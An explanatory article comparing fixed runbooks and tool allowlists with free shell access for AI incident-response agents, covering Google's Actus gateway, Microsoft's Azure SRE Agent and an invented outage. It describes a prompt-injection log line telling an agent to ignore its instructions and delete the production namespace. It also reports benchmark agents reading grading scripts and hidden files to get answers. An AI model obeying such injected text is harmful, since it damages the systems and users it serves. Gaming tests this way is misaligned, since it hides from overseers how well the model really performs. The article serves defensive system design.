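# Approved Runbooks and Tool Allowlists versus Free Command Writing in AI Incident-Response Agents

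## Incidents, runbooks and the commands an agent can run

An incident agent is a program that uses a language model to investigate failures in running computer services. It calls tools, such as error log search, and some agents also propose or carry out repairs. Google's engineers use one on their own systems, and Microsoft and Amazon sell them to cloud customers. The people who build these agents disagree about how much freedom an agent should have when it acts. Some let it choose from a list of actions that engineers approved in advance, while others let it write its own commands, as an engineer would. Many products fall somewhere in between.

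### From the alert to the lasting fix

Companies that run online services keep an engineer on call at all hours, often a site reliability engineer (SRE), whose job is to keep services working. At Google, this engineer typically has five minutes to acknowledge an alert, the automatic message that opens most incidents. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises teams to trigger alerts on symptoms that customers experience rather than on the system's internal behaviour, because internal readings are a poor guide to harm to users. This advice is sensible, but it means the engineer learns that payments are failing without learning why.

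Diagnosis is finding the cause of an incident. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in their survey of the field, define the three main forms of evidence. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use. Logs are records of single events, such as an error message. Traces follow one request through all the services that handle it. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of its handbook for SREs, describes the work as a cycle of guessing a cause and testing the guess. An engineer can test a guess by comparing the state of the system with what the guess implies, or by "treating" the system, which means changing it in a controlled way and observing the result. The most recent change is a good early guess, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of a large cloud service in which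 bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of the severe incidents.

Mitigation is any action that stops or reduces the harm to users, whether or not anyone knows the cause. The most common mitigation is rolling a program back to its previous version. Others are restarting it, adding capacity, or draining a region, which means sending its traffic elsewhere. Later, someone repairs the defect itself, and the team writes a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and what to change.

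Engineers often mitigate an outage before they diagnose it. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, put mitigation directly after the alert, "often before we even know why it broke", and the search for the root cause after that. An essay that O'Reilly published jointly with Google explains that users suffer until something stops the harm, and that nobody has found a reliable way to speed up understanding. A team can, however, build a few generic mitigations in advance, which work against many kinds of outage and don't require an engineer to fully understand the current one. Google's handbook compares mitigating first with the training of pilots, who learn that in an emergency they must fly the aeroplane before they work out what is wrong with it.

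Google's *Incident Response* describes an outage in which engineers had no such tool. One morning, customers in Europe could not create new clusters, the groups of machines that run their software. The alert reached the on-call engineer at 6:41. The team had a plausible cause by 9:56, a corrupt file that each new cluster tried to fetch, and began rebuilding software to fetch the file from elsewhere. At 10:59, with the rebuild 90% done, they discovered another place that used the bad path and had to start again. Errors reached zero at 12:11. In its review, Google faulted the service for having no generic mitigation ready.

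Mitigating an incident before understanding it has limits too. Google calls generic mitigations blunt instruments that may cause disruptions of their own. In another Google incident, a fault in the Google Home speaker, engineers stopped the harm three times, but it kept coming back until they found the bug. The O'Reilly essay describes an engineer who drains a region because a new release is causing errors there, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next region receives the release. She needed to know what kind of failure it was, though not necessarily its exact cause.

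Agents, too, sometimes fix faults they have misdiagnosed and fail to fix faults they have diagnosed correctly. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) injected faults into live test systems and had several agents attempt 90 problems, three times each. The agents repaired the system in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent and the conditions, and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. In some of the repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis, the agent had matched a familiar symptom to a remedy that happened to work. In others, it noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new guess and tried again. Retrying does little harm on a test system, but on a real one each failed attempt is another change to a service that is already in trouble.

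### What the commands are, and how an agent issues them

Much of this software runs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts, stops and replaces containers, which are programs bundled with everything they need to run. Kubernetes manages containers in small units called pods, and a busy service usually runs as many identical pods, so losing one has little effect. Engineers inspect and change a Kubernetes cluster with kubectl, a command-line program. For example, `kubectl get pods` lists the pods and `kubectl delete pod` removes one. A cloud API is the set of requests software can send to create, inspect, change or delete the servers, databases and networks that a customer rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A shell is a program that runs the commands someone types, including kubectl commands, and can combine them into a script.

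A read command only inspects a system, while a write command changes it. Every command runs under credentials, an identity with a set of permissions. The cloud platform checks these permissions itself, and nothing the agent writes can change the result unless the permissions allow it to change permissions.

An agent here is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, a definition from the software developer Simon Willison. An ordinary program gives the model the alert and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a request for the last hundred log lines of a certain pod. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request based on everything so far. This repeats until the model offers a diagnosis, makes a repair or runs out of time.

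The model produces only text, so any restriction has to be applied between that text and the live system. The program can refuse to run a request, or the platform can reject it. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) sketch how an agent would handle a service that slows down after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few targeted queries and proposes switching off the new feature or shifting traffic away. Software outside the model then checks the proposal against policy and applies it to a small part of the system first, reversing it automatically if things get worse.

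In SREGym, read-only kubectl commands made up 60% to 72% of all tool calls, and agents issued about 19 to 28 read commands before their first attempt at a repair. Two commands, one that lists the state of resources and one that prints logs, accounted for around 87% of the reads. Working on the same cluster, the three agents differed more in the commands they used to make changes than in the ones they used to read. Stratus, an agent built for incident response, favoured `kubectl patch`, which edits a setting in place, while the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex favoured `kubectl rollout`, which restarts a service.

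### From a fixed list to a free shell

Most approaches fit one of six designs. The table lists them in order of increasing freedom and shows what the model can write under each to restart an example service named `search`.

| Design | What the model can write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook without parameters | The name of a stored procedure | `restart-search` |
| Runbook with parameters | The name, and values for its blanks | `restart-service`, with service = `search` and 4 pods at a time |
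| Narrow tools | Calls to single-purpose functions, in any order | `list_pods(search)`, then `restart_pod(search-17)` |
| Wide tool with listed subcommands | Any kubectl command of a listed type | `kubectl rollout restart deployment/search` runs; `kubectl delete` does not |
| Free shell, limited credentials | Any command or script, within the permissions of the credentials | A script that restarts only the pods using over 90% of their memory |
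| Free shell, administrator rights | Any command or script, on anything | The same script, or one that deletes the cluster |

A narrow tool does one thing and accepts only parameters of declared types and ranges. For example, it might require the number of pods to be a whole number between 1 and 10. A wide tool accepts any command for a whole system. The list of permitted subcommands in the fourth row is an allowlist, so the program refuses any subcommand that is not on it. People sometimes list forbidden commands instead, which allows every command the author didn't think to forbid.

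Real systems sit at various points along this range. Google's agent picks a playbook from a closed set of mitigation types and fills in the variables. In GuardedAct, the research system described in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model has exactly five actions: restart, drain, shift traffic, limit the rate of requests, and roll back a configuration. Tian and colleagues give their agents 19 tools, and a policy layer checks the target of every write and limits how many writes an agent can make per session. *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (sanchitmehta, 2025) describes Microsoft's move from over a hundred narrow tools to kubectl and `az`, the Azure command line. According to AWS's *Document history*, operators can direct its agent to make changes under a separate role with higher permissions.

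The order is less strict than a table makes it look, because an agent's freedom depends on the range of values a parameter can hold. One of the tools in SRE-Marathon accepts a patch to a service's source code, and others build and deploy the result. Each tool does one thing, but the patch can contain nearly any change to the program, so the agent still has a good deal of freedom. Similarly, a runbook that took a script as its parameter would be equivalent to a free shell.

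A builder can use different designs for different parts of an agent's work. Bilal and colleagues define a level of autonomy by three separate things: the read tools, the write tools, and the gates a write must pass, such as a policy check or a person's approval. An agent can have a free shell for investigating and only two runbooks for making changes. Approval is also a separate choice, since a person can approve either a runbook name or a forty-line script.

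### Two meanings of "runbook"

Vendors use "runbook" for two different things, and AWS has used it for both. An executable runbook is a tested procedure stored as code, which a person or agent starts by name with a few parameters. AWS's *Creating your own runbooks* describes how an author writes the steps in YAML or JSON, two text formats for structured data, and the platform runs them in sequence, passing the output of one to the next. AWS also supplies many runbooks, including `AWS-RestartEC2Instance`, which restarts a rented server, and its *Systems Manager Automation Runbook Reference* lists the parameters and steps of each. Whoever starts a runbook can set its parameters but cannot otherwise change its steps.

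A written runbook is a set of instructions in prose. The runbooks in AWS's *DevOps Agent runbooks* were hints of this kind that customers typed in to guide the company's incident agent. AWS later converted them all into what it calls skills. AWS's *DevOps Agent Skills* includes an example for a slow database. It tells the agent to check whether open connections exceed 80% of the maximum and whether free storage has dropped below 20%, then find the slowest queries and finish with a prioritized list of remedies, but it leaves the agent to work out the commands.

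Google's playbook falls between the two. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe it as an instruction the system creates on the spot for an agent. It can include the command to run, along with directions for checking that the change worked and for undoing it.

Whether a runbook is executable or written decides where a product belongs in the table. An executable runbook limits what the agent does, provided that the agent has no other way to act. A written runbook imposes no such limit, so an agent with a free shell can still run any command its credentials allow, including when it misreads or skips a step. A product whose agent "uses approved runbooks" could therefore belong in the first row or the last.

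### Four measures and one formula

The arguments between the two camps turn on four properties of a design.

*Diagnostic reach* is what an agent can find out about a failing system with its tools. If a disk is full and no tool reports disk space, the agent can't find the cause, however good its model is. Agents often find out much less than their tools allow. On a SREGym problem with intermittent disk errors, agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk in any run.

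*Predictability* is how well one can tell in advance which actions an agent may take in a given situation. An engineer can list and rehearse every possibility with GuardedAct's five actions, but nobody can do this for a shell.

*Reviewability* is how well a person can judge a proposed action before it runs, in the time available. To review "restart `search`", a person has to decide whether a restart is a good idea. A long script is harder to review because the person also has to work out what it does, possibly in the middle of the night.

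*Blast radius* is the largest harm that a wrong action could do, given the actions open to the agent and the state of the system. This one needs a little notation. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the tools let the agent name, and $C$ the set that its credentials permit. The agent can do only what lies in both:

$$R = A \cap C$$

Suppose an agent has tools to restart, scale and roll back, and credentials that permit restarting, scaling and deleting. Then $R$ contains only restarting and scaling, because the agent lacks permission to roll back and has no tool for deleting. With a free shell, $A$ contains practically every command, so $R$ is practically the same as $C$. With a few narrow tools running under broad credentials, $R$ equals $A$, and safety depends on the tools' code.

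Now let $h(a, s)$ be the harm that action $a$ does when the system is in state $s$. For an outage one could count it in what Google calls bad customer minutes, the time during which users get a degraded service, though lost data needs some other unit. The blast radius in state $s$ is the worst case over everything the agent can do:

$$B(s) = \max_{a \in R} h(a, s)$$

Whether an action is safe also depends on the state of the system. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that rolling back a program is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a new configuration. Each action also changes the state, so an agent that has made one bad change may face a larger $B$ with its next action.

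Cai and colleagues use "blast radius" differently, to mean the estimated harm from one proposed action. They simulate the action on a model of the system. For every service within three dependency steps of the target, they multiply a weight for its traffic by the fraction of the simulated period in which it would run badly, then add up the products. $B(s)$ depends on the permission, so it has the same value whichever action the model picks, and it includes disasters that the model may never come close to causing. An operator can use the estimate to decide whether to approve a restart, and $B(s)$ to decide what access to grant in the first place.

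### An invented outage

A hypothetical online shop processes payments through a service called `checkout`, which runs on Kubernetes as 40 pods. Each pod may use at most 1 GiB (1,024 MiB) of memory, and Kubernetes kills a container that exceeds its limit. All 40 pods read their settings from one shared ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object that stores configuration separately from the program. The settings include the size of the cache, where each pod keeps recently used data in memory.

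At 02:48 someone raises the cache size from 256 MiB to 2 GiB by editing the live ConfigMap directly instead of releasing a new version of the service. At 03:00 pods start crashing.

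## The case for choosing from approved actions

Engineers who favour approved actions would give the shop's agent a short list of repairs, such as restarting a service or rolling it back, and no way to do anything else. Their reasoning predates language models. It is based on least privilege, the rule that a person or program should hold only the permissions its job requires, and on long experience of skilled people accidentally damaging live systems.

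### How engineers lost their shells

Google's engineers used to administer servers through SSH, a program that opens a shell on a distant machine. In *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) describe an engineer who means to shut down a service in a cluster that no customer is using, but shuts it down in a busy one instead. The engineer might have mistyped the cluster's name, pasted an old command from the clipboard or used the wrong terminal window. Both commands are valid and the engineer has permission to run both, so nothing stops the wrong one.

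Under Google's Zero Touch Prod rule, automation makes each change to production, software checks the change first, or an engineer uses an emergency route that leaves a record. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presents a case study of safe proxies, which perform some of these checks. An engineer sends a command to the proxy, and the servers refuse commands from anywhere else except in emergencies. The proxy checks the command against a policy, waits for a second person's approval if the command is sensitive, runs it and logs the result. It can also spread a mass restart over time, so someone can notice a mistake before it reaches every machine.

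In that case study, Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and it covers the whole programme, not just the proxies. Proxies also have drawbacks, since they need maintenance, can lock everyone out if they fail, and add policies that may contain mistakes.

By 2024 most Google staff had no shell on production machines. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) describes what replaced it. Google prefers narrow APIs with a few methods, which suit teams that had used SSH to run a small number of known commands, for example from a playbook. For teams that can't predict which commands they will need, a proxy runs whatever the policy allows, and engineers can still run other commands with a colleague's approval when no playbook covers a failure.

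Self-healing systems detect a fault and apply a repair from a fixed set without human involvement. Kubernetes does this when it restarts a crashed container. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas remark that the hardest part of automation is often triggering the script at the right moment. A rule such as "restart when memory passes 90%" helps with a program that slowly leaks memory but not with a bad configuration file. A language model can read the alert, the logs and the release history before it chooses a repair. On this view, an incident agent is a better trigger for repairs that engineers already trust. In *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser state the principle that Google need not replace conventional automation that already works.

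### From symptom to repair at Google

*AI in SRE*, a longer paper under the same title by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's incident agent, AI Operator, as the first responder to production alerts. The agent runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents, and can start sub-agents to examine one part of the problem in more depth. It can investigate fairly freely, but its repairs are restricted.

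Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a command-line assistant that Google's engineers use. To choose a repair, the model classifies the symptoms in the alert and matches them to one of Google's standard mitigations. In their walkthrough, it selected `borg_task_restart`, which restarts a program on Borg, Google's internal counterpart to Kubernetes, but the restart failed. Each tool has a label for its possible impact, such as safe, reversible or destructive. A separate policy layer can block even a valid request, such as a global restart at peak traffic.

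AI Operator cannot carry out its own choice. It has to go through Actus, a service that stands between agents and production:

1. Actus offers the agent a list of mitigation tools, filtered for the situation.
2. The agent submits a request. Actus fills in the remaining parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. Actus performs a dry run of the plan, which reports what would change without changing it. Google requires this mode of every system that agents may act on.
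4. Actus checks that the action addresses an open incident and looks for other actions under way that might conflict with it.
5. If the risk score is high or production is in an abnormal state, Actus sends the request to an engineer for approval, even if the agent could normally have acted alone.
6. Actus executes the plan and polls the infrastructure, meaning that it queries it repeatedly, until it can tell whether the action succeeded.

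The paper also calls Actus an "Actuation Agent", but describes its safety boundaries as deterministic, so the same request in the same conditions gets the same answer, however persuasive the model's explanation is. Google also wants the tools behind Actus to be unable to take down production on their own, whoever calls them. Before a drain, for example, software checks that enough capacity remains elsewhere and enforces a global limit on the rate of such actions. Agents have their own identities, separate from those of the engineers who built them, and get permissions only on demand.

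AI Operator waits for a set period after a repair, then stops if the alert has cleared or investigates again and forms a new plan if it hasn't. When it can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it hands over to an engineer and posts its whole investigation. Engineers can also intervene at any time with Google's Red Button, which can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the right to act alone from every agent at once.

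Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but not how often it chose the right mitigation. The time savings they do publish come from tools that help people investigate. The case for Google's design therefore rests more on its logic than on results.

### Five levels of autonomy

Google sorts its agents' work into five levels, according to which tasks an agent performs and which a person keeps.

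| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Directs a repair of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| L3, high | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person |
| L4, full | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

One agent can work at different levels on different incidents. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept its suggestion, and at L3 for minor incidents. When Actus sends a risky request to a person, it moves that request from L3 down to L2.

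To move up to L3 for a type of incident, an agent has to do well against a record of what engineers did in past incidents. When a Google engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a structured description of the repair for this record, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. Nightly tests compare the agent's answers with the records of recent incidents. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the record exactly, so an agent that answers "roll back" must also name the right program and version.

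A test like this is much easier to build when the agent chooses from a fixed set of repairs. Nobody can rerun last month's outage to see whether a different repair would have worked, so the best available check is whether the agent would have done what the engineers did. Software can easily compare two calls to the same tool, but it can't reliably tell whether two scripts do the same thing in different words or nearly the same thing with one disastrous difference. The test marks down different repairs that would also have worked, and it counts the engineers' mistakes as correct. But it gives Google a score to check before letting an agent act alone.

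At L4, an agent would plan its own sequence of actions for incidents that no simple playbook covers, try alternatives and undo any that made things worse. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Actus as the gateway for all autonomous changes, so even this agent would use only approved tools.

### What the approval covers

Google's system writes some playbooks on the spot, and its agents generate others from past incidents and keep revising the old ones, according to Malesevic and Heiser. An agent may well follow a playbook that no person has read or approved.

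Engineers approve the typed tools beforehand. For `borg_task_restart`, that means its code, the parameters it accepts and the label for its impact. A bad playbook can direct the agent to restart the wrong program, or to do two sensible things in the wrong order, and the tools will run if each step passes its checks. But it can't make the agent do something for which no tool exists. In practice, Google limits the agent's actions but not its plans, so its design belongs with narrow tools rather than executable runbooks.

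### Why a short list should make errors smaller

Engineers can test a finite set of actions before any incident happens. A team with GuardedAct's five actions could rehearse each one on a test cluster, at the smallest and largest values of its parameters, and fix whatever breaks. However, the team can test every $a$ in $R$ in only a few of the states $s$, and $h(a, s)$ may be large in a state that nobody tried. Five actions also make $5^4 = 625$ different four-step sequences, before counting parameters. The security community OWASP's list of risks for AI agents, as summarised by Microsoft, includes the misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe chaining.

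Larry Maccherone, a software founder quoted by ReversingLabs, thinks approval in advance is mistaken for agents because an agent's behaviour is new on every run, and nobody can approve behaviour that doesn't exist yet. People who favour short lists can accept this argument because they approve only the actions an agent can take, not its decisions.

With a narrow tool, engineers can also enforce limits in one place. In *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents*, Meesala (2026) describes building an agent that was sometimes confidently wrong when tested in a simulated system with injected faults. In Meesala's example, a short script checks every configuration change the agent proposes and blocks values outside set ranges: 5 to 100 database connections, 1 to 4 retries, and 60 to 3,600 seconds for data to stay in the cache. The script also rejects any setting it doesn't recognise.

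Enforcing the same limits on a shell is much harder. An agent could shut down a service by scaling it to zero pods, patching its settings, deleting it, or running a script that calls the Kubernetes API directly, and a filter would have to recognise all of these. Ordinary permissions are of limited help because they control whether an identity may change a setting, but usually not which values are sensible. The drawback of a built-in range is that engineers choose it before the incident, so the script will reject a setting of 150 connections if that is outside the range, even when it is the right fix.

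Approved actions also limit the mistakes a model can make. With a list of typed tools, it can only choose the wrong action or give the action a wrong parameter. If it writes shell commands, it can also misremember a flag, leave a variable empty so that a command meant for one folder applies to the whole disk, or write a loop that continues after its first error. Software can easily check a parameter, for example by confirming that a service called `checkout` exists or that version 87 has run in production.

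An approved list prevents an agent from taking any action outside it, but a small mistake with an approved action can still do serious harm. For example, a rollback to the wrong version may remove a security fix released after that version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI-written code speeds up releases and dozens of changes pile up between versions.

Restricting an agent to approved actions matters most when someone causes an error on purpose. The logs an agent reads contain text from outsiders, such as web addresses and error messages. Meesala gives the example of a prompt injection attack, in which a log line contains instructions to ignore the agent's existing instructions and delete the production namespace, the part of the cluster that holds the live services. Filters catch some of these attacks, but Meesala considers it a stronger defence to give the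 agent no tool for deleting namespaces, because it then can't delete one even if it tries to follow the instructions. An attacker might still trick the agent into an unnecessary restart.

### Support from security guidance

OWASP, which publishes widely used guidance on software security, gives much the same advice for all applications built on language models. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces excessive agency to a system having more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It advises developers to avoid open-ended tools "where possible", such as one that runs shell commands. If an application needs to write its output to a file, OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files, because a shell would also let the model run any other command. It also recommends that the downstream system, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed. It treats logging and rate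 limits as secondary because they reduce the damage without preventing the action that causes it.

The next edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August, moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes the risk in the same terms, as functionality, permissions or autonomy beyond what is necessary. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), three quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a practitioner vote and one quarter from 6,639 recorded incidents, and the two largely agreed on excessive agency. The document's general advice is to build a system in which nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool.

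The ranking is good evidence that agents with too much power cause trouble. It is weaker evidence for narrow tools, because it doesn't compare them with a shell with tightly restricted credentials, and because most outages involve no attacker.

Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for phone app developers, recommends a tool that reads one type of setting over a tool that can execute any shell command. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, recommends the minimum permissions for approved tasks and human approval for high-impact actions. AWS keeps a curated list of changes that its incident agent may make. The Australian advice is easier to satisfy than the Android advice, because least privilege restricts what a program can do, however it phrases its requests. An organisation could give an agent a full shell with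 severely restricted credentials and still comply with that principle. The case for narrow tools therefore depends on the other arguments, about testing, built-in limits and simpler mistakes.

### The checkout outage with approved actions

Suppose the shop has copied Google's design on a small scale. Its agent has a few read-only tools and can make three repairs: restart a service, roll back its deployment, or add pods. In Kubernetes, a deployment is the object that records which version of a program should run and in how many pods.

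Each `checkout` pod loads its cache when it starts. The cache size is now 2 GiB, so a restarted pod soon exceeds its 1 GiB memory limit and Kubernetes kills it again. By 03:04 payments are failing and the alert has reached the agent. Its tools show that the pods are running out of memory. The tool for recent changes reads the release log, whose newest entry is version 88 of `checkout`, from the previous afternoon. The edit at 02:48 bypassed the release system, so it isn't in the log.

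Restarting looks useless, since Kubernetes has already restarted every pod several times. Any added pods would presumably crash too. That leaves a recent release and a sudden memory problem, which often occur together, so at 03:09 the agent requests a rollback of `checkout` to version 87. The shop's gateway, its small version of Actus, confirms that an incident is open and no release is in progress. The dry run correctly shows that all 40 pods would move from version 88 to version 87, but it can't show whether payments will recover. Because payments are critical, the on-call engineer must approve the rollback, and does so at 03:11.

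The new pods crash too, because a deployment's history includes the program's version and the name of the ConfigMap that the pods read, but not the ConfigMap's contents. Version 87 therefore reads the same edited settings as version 88 and loads the same oversized cache.

At 03:16 the gateway reports that the rollback has failed. The agent investigates again and finds that two versions of the program crash identically, which suggests that the fault is outside the program. None of the agent's three repairs can change a ConfigMap. At 03:19 it hands the incident to the engineer, along with the memory readings, details of the failed rollback and its reasoning. She opens the ConfigMap, finds the 2 GiB setting, restores it to 256 MiB and restarts the service. Payments recover at 03:26.

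People who favour approved actions would accept this outcome. The failed repair took ten minutes, and somebody has to release version 88 again in the morning, but the agent could not overwrite the ConfigMap with a guess or raise the memory limit on 40 pods until the machines beneath them ran out of memory. The next day, they would also add a fourth repair that restores a service's previous configuration, as GuardedAct's list already does. That repair could have ended the outage at the first attempt if the agent had chosen it and the shop had kept a copy of the old settings. Kubernetes doesn't keep a copy when someone edits a ConfigMap in place.

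## The case for letting the agent write its own commands

Microsoft first built Azure SRE Agent, its incident agent, by adding missing repairs the day after an outage, as the shop's engineers would. Microsoft engineering manager sanchitmehta has explained why the team stopped. The account comes from the vendor, but it is frank about what went wrong, and researchers have since tested parts of the argument on other kinds of work.

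### A hundred tools, then fifty agents

The team did not trust the model with production systems, so it wrote a separate tool for every action and put guardrails on each one. Within two weeks the agent had more than a hundred tools, and its instructions read like a policy manual. When a user hit a case that no tool covered, the engineers wrote another tool. When the agent misused a tool, they added a guardrail, and when the guardrail got in the way of legitimate work, they added an exception. The backlog kept growing. The agent handled the situations the engineers had foreseen but did badly on others.

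The engineers then replaced the catalogue with two general tools, one that runs any `az` command and one that runs any `kubectl` command. Azure has hundreds of services, and the agent could now use the parts that nobody had written a tool for.

Encouraged by this, the team built more than fifty specialised agents, each with its own instructions and one Azure service to cover. An agent that could not solve a problem passed it to another, along with its results so far. This worked with a few agents but not with fifty. The agents almost always failed on problems that needed more than four handoffs. Sometimes the first agent told a user that it couldn't help, because it had no record of the right specialist three handoffs away. Sometimes agents passed a problem back and forth without progress. A specialist could also spend a whole investigation on its own service when the cause was in another.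 This happens less to human specialists because their knowledge overlaps. The team eventually merged the specialists into a handful of generalists with five core tools.

The specialist agents' failure is weak evidence against narrow tools, since agents that divide their work badly would presumably fail with any tools. But a generalist with narrow tools would have needed hundreds of them at once, so the team could merge its agents only because it already had broad tools.

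sanchitmehta (2026), in *The Agent that investigates itself*, describes a further redesign. By then the agent could investigate and mitigate about half the incidents of many internal teams by itself. But it did best where engineers had prepared the ground with response plans, specialist agents and ready-made log queries, and on anything new it had nowhere to start. The team put everything the agent might consult, including source code, runbooks and notes from past investigations, into a workspace of ordinary files, and gave it a full shell to search them. On new kinds of incident, the share of investigations that on-call engineers judged to have addressed the real cause rose from 45% to 75%.

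### What the model already knows

Language models learn `kubectl` and `az` in training from the large amount of public text that uses them. When Microsoft's team hid these programs behind its own functions, the model had to rely on the team's descriptions of those functions instead of what it had learned. sanchitmehta calls this fighting the model's priors.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this knowledge varies. The team, from the software company ServiceNow, gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms, such as creating or updating records. In one test, an agent could save notes on what it had learned and reuse them in later tasks. On GitLab, a widely used platform for software development, it wrote only two files of notes, which raised its success rate by 1.6 percentage points. On ERPNext, a less common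 platform, it wrote 25 files and gained 5.3 points. Many of the notes recorded traps. For example, the agent found that setting ERPNext's `so_required` to 1 allows invoices without a sales order, despite the setting's name. Bechard and colleagues ran each platform's tasks once, in a fixed order and with one model, so the sizes of the gains are rough.

An incident agent needs public knowledge, such as the syntax of `kubectl`, and private knowledge, such as the names of a company's log tables. sanchitmehta concedes that models invented table names, guessed at columns and sent queries to the wrong cluster, and that teams had good reason to write the queries for them. Microsoft addressed this by letting the agent read the source code that produces the logs. The argument from training therefore works well for `kubectl` and `az`, but it works for private systems only when the agent can look up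 the details it needs.

The case for free command writing applies to changes as well as to queries, because a model that can write `kubectl get` can also write `kubectl patch`. But a model can write a correct command at the wrong moment, and a mistaken change can do much more harm than a mistaken query, which usually only means running another one.

### Room in the context

A model's context is all the text it works from at each step, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the results so far. Every tool description takes up space even if the agent never calls the tool, and sanchitmehta reports that answers get worse well before the context is full. An agent with two wide tools needs only two descriptions, so they take up little of the context.

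Results can take far more space than descriptions. One internal log table at Microsoft has about 3,000 columns, and fewer than ten rows came to more than 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That overflowed the context, and the user got an error. The platform now saves large results as files, and the agent writes commands to pick out the parts it needs. The team made a similar change to the analysis of metrics. The agent used to look for anomalies by reading some 50,000 tokens of measurements, but now it writes a short Python program to do the calculation. Metrics had been the biggest source of tool failures, and after the change the team saw none.

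In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, gave two models 654 office tasks under five arrangements. Agents with only a shell used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than agents with only narrow tools, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They also scored about 25 points higher out of 100 on tasks in a simulated software company and about 6 points higher on tasks in banking, consulting and law. Adding the narrow tools to the shell brought no measurable gain.

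However, a builder can save tokens without giving the agent a free shell. Some agents wrote programs that could call only the approved tools, which let them loop over the tools and keep intermediate results out of the model's context. They used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than agents that called the same tools one at a time, with broadly similar scores. Mak and colleagues recommend this arrangement where a company's rules require a fixed catalogue of tools. Bechard and colleagues found that agents with narrow tools cost less to run than terminal agents with two of the four models, and more with the other two.

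This argument applies almost entirely to investigation. An agent may read thousands of log lines before it changes one setting, and a list of five repairs takes up very little of its context.

### Combinations nobody planned

One of Microsoft's own deployments of Azure OpenAI, a service that hosts language models, began to fail, and the team asked the agent to find out why. No prepared workflow covered the problem. The agent read the deployment logs and found a quota error, meaning the account had reached a usage limit. It looked up the account's limits, found the right category of support request and filed a ticket. An email the next morning confirmed the quota increase. The agent could do every step with `az`. The old design had no specialist for that service and no tool for filing support requests, so sanchitmehta thinks it could not have done this.

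The quota case is a single success that the vendor chose to publish, but it shows how a list of mitigations can omit an ordinary repair. Restarting, rolling back and adding capacity don't fix a quota problem. The solution was to file a form requesting an increase, which changed nothing in production until Azure raised the quota.

In another case, an alert indicated that Microsoft's models were reusing less of their stored input, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. The agent found that part of the alarm was false: requests to one model averaged about 180 tokens, and that model stores only inputs of at least 4,096 tokens. For another model, the reuse rate really had fallen, from about 70% to 48% in a week. The agent used the release history to trace the drop to a code change that had reordered the input, and it submitted fixes for both problems. Engineers could have built a tool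 for each of these steps, but they would have had to guess beforehand that someone investigating an alert about stored input would want to read a code change.

In tests by Bechard and colleagues on ServiceNow's platform, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a public set of 83 narrow tools completed 11.5% of tasks, against 73.6% for an agent with a terminal. On ERPNext, agents with seven general tools that could read and edit any type of record did much better, completing 55.6% of tasks against 67.6% with a terminal. Giving the agent a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API closed nearly all of the gap, so most of the terminal's benefit came from being able to send any request, and little from the shell itself.

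Bechard and colleagues used existing tool sets without filling the gaps, whereas a company building for its own incidents would fill them. Their figures are for a poor catalogue, and a well-maintained one would do better.

Agents also find combinations that nobody wants. While building their test, Mak et al. saw agents with shell access look up answers in the benchmark's public grading scripts and read the files that defined simulated colleagues instead of asking those colleagues. The researchers had to block the repository and encrypt the files.

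### Who maintains the tools

Someone has to write each narrow tool, describe it to the model and update it when the underlying service changes. `az` and `kubectl` already have maintainers, who keep them working for human users. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a page of product announcements, in November 2026 the company extended its agent to Google's cloud by giving it `gcloud`, Google's command line, and to Amazon's by connecting it to a set of tools that AWS runs. Wrapping either cloud one function at a time would have meant building another catalogue like the hundred-tool one.

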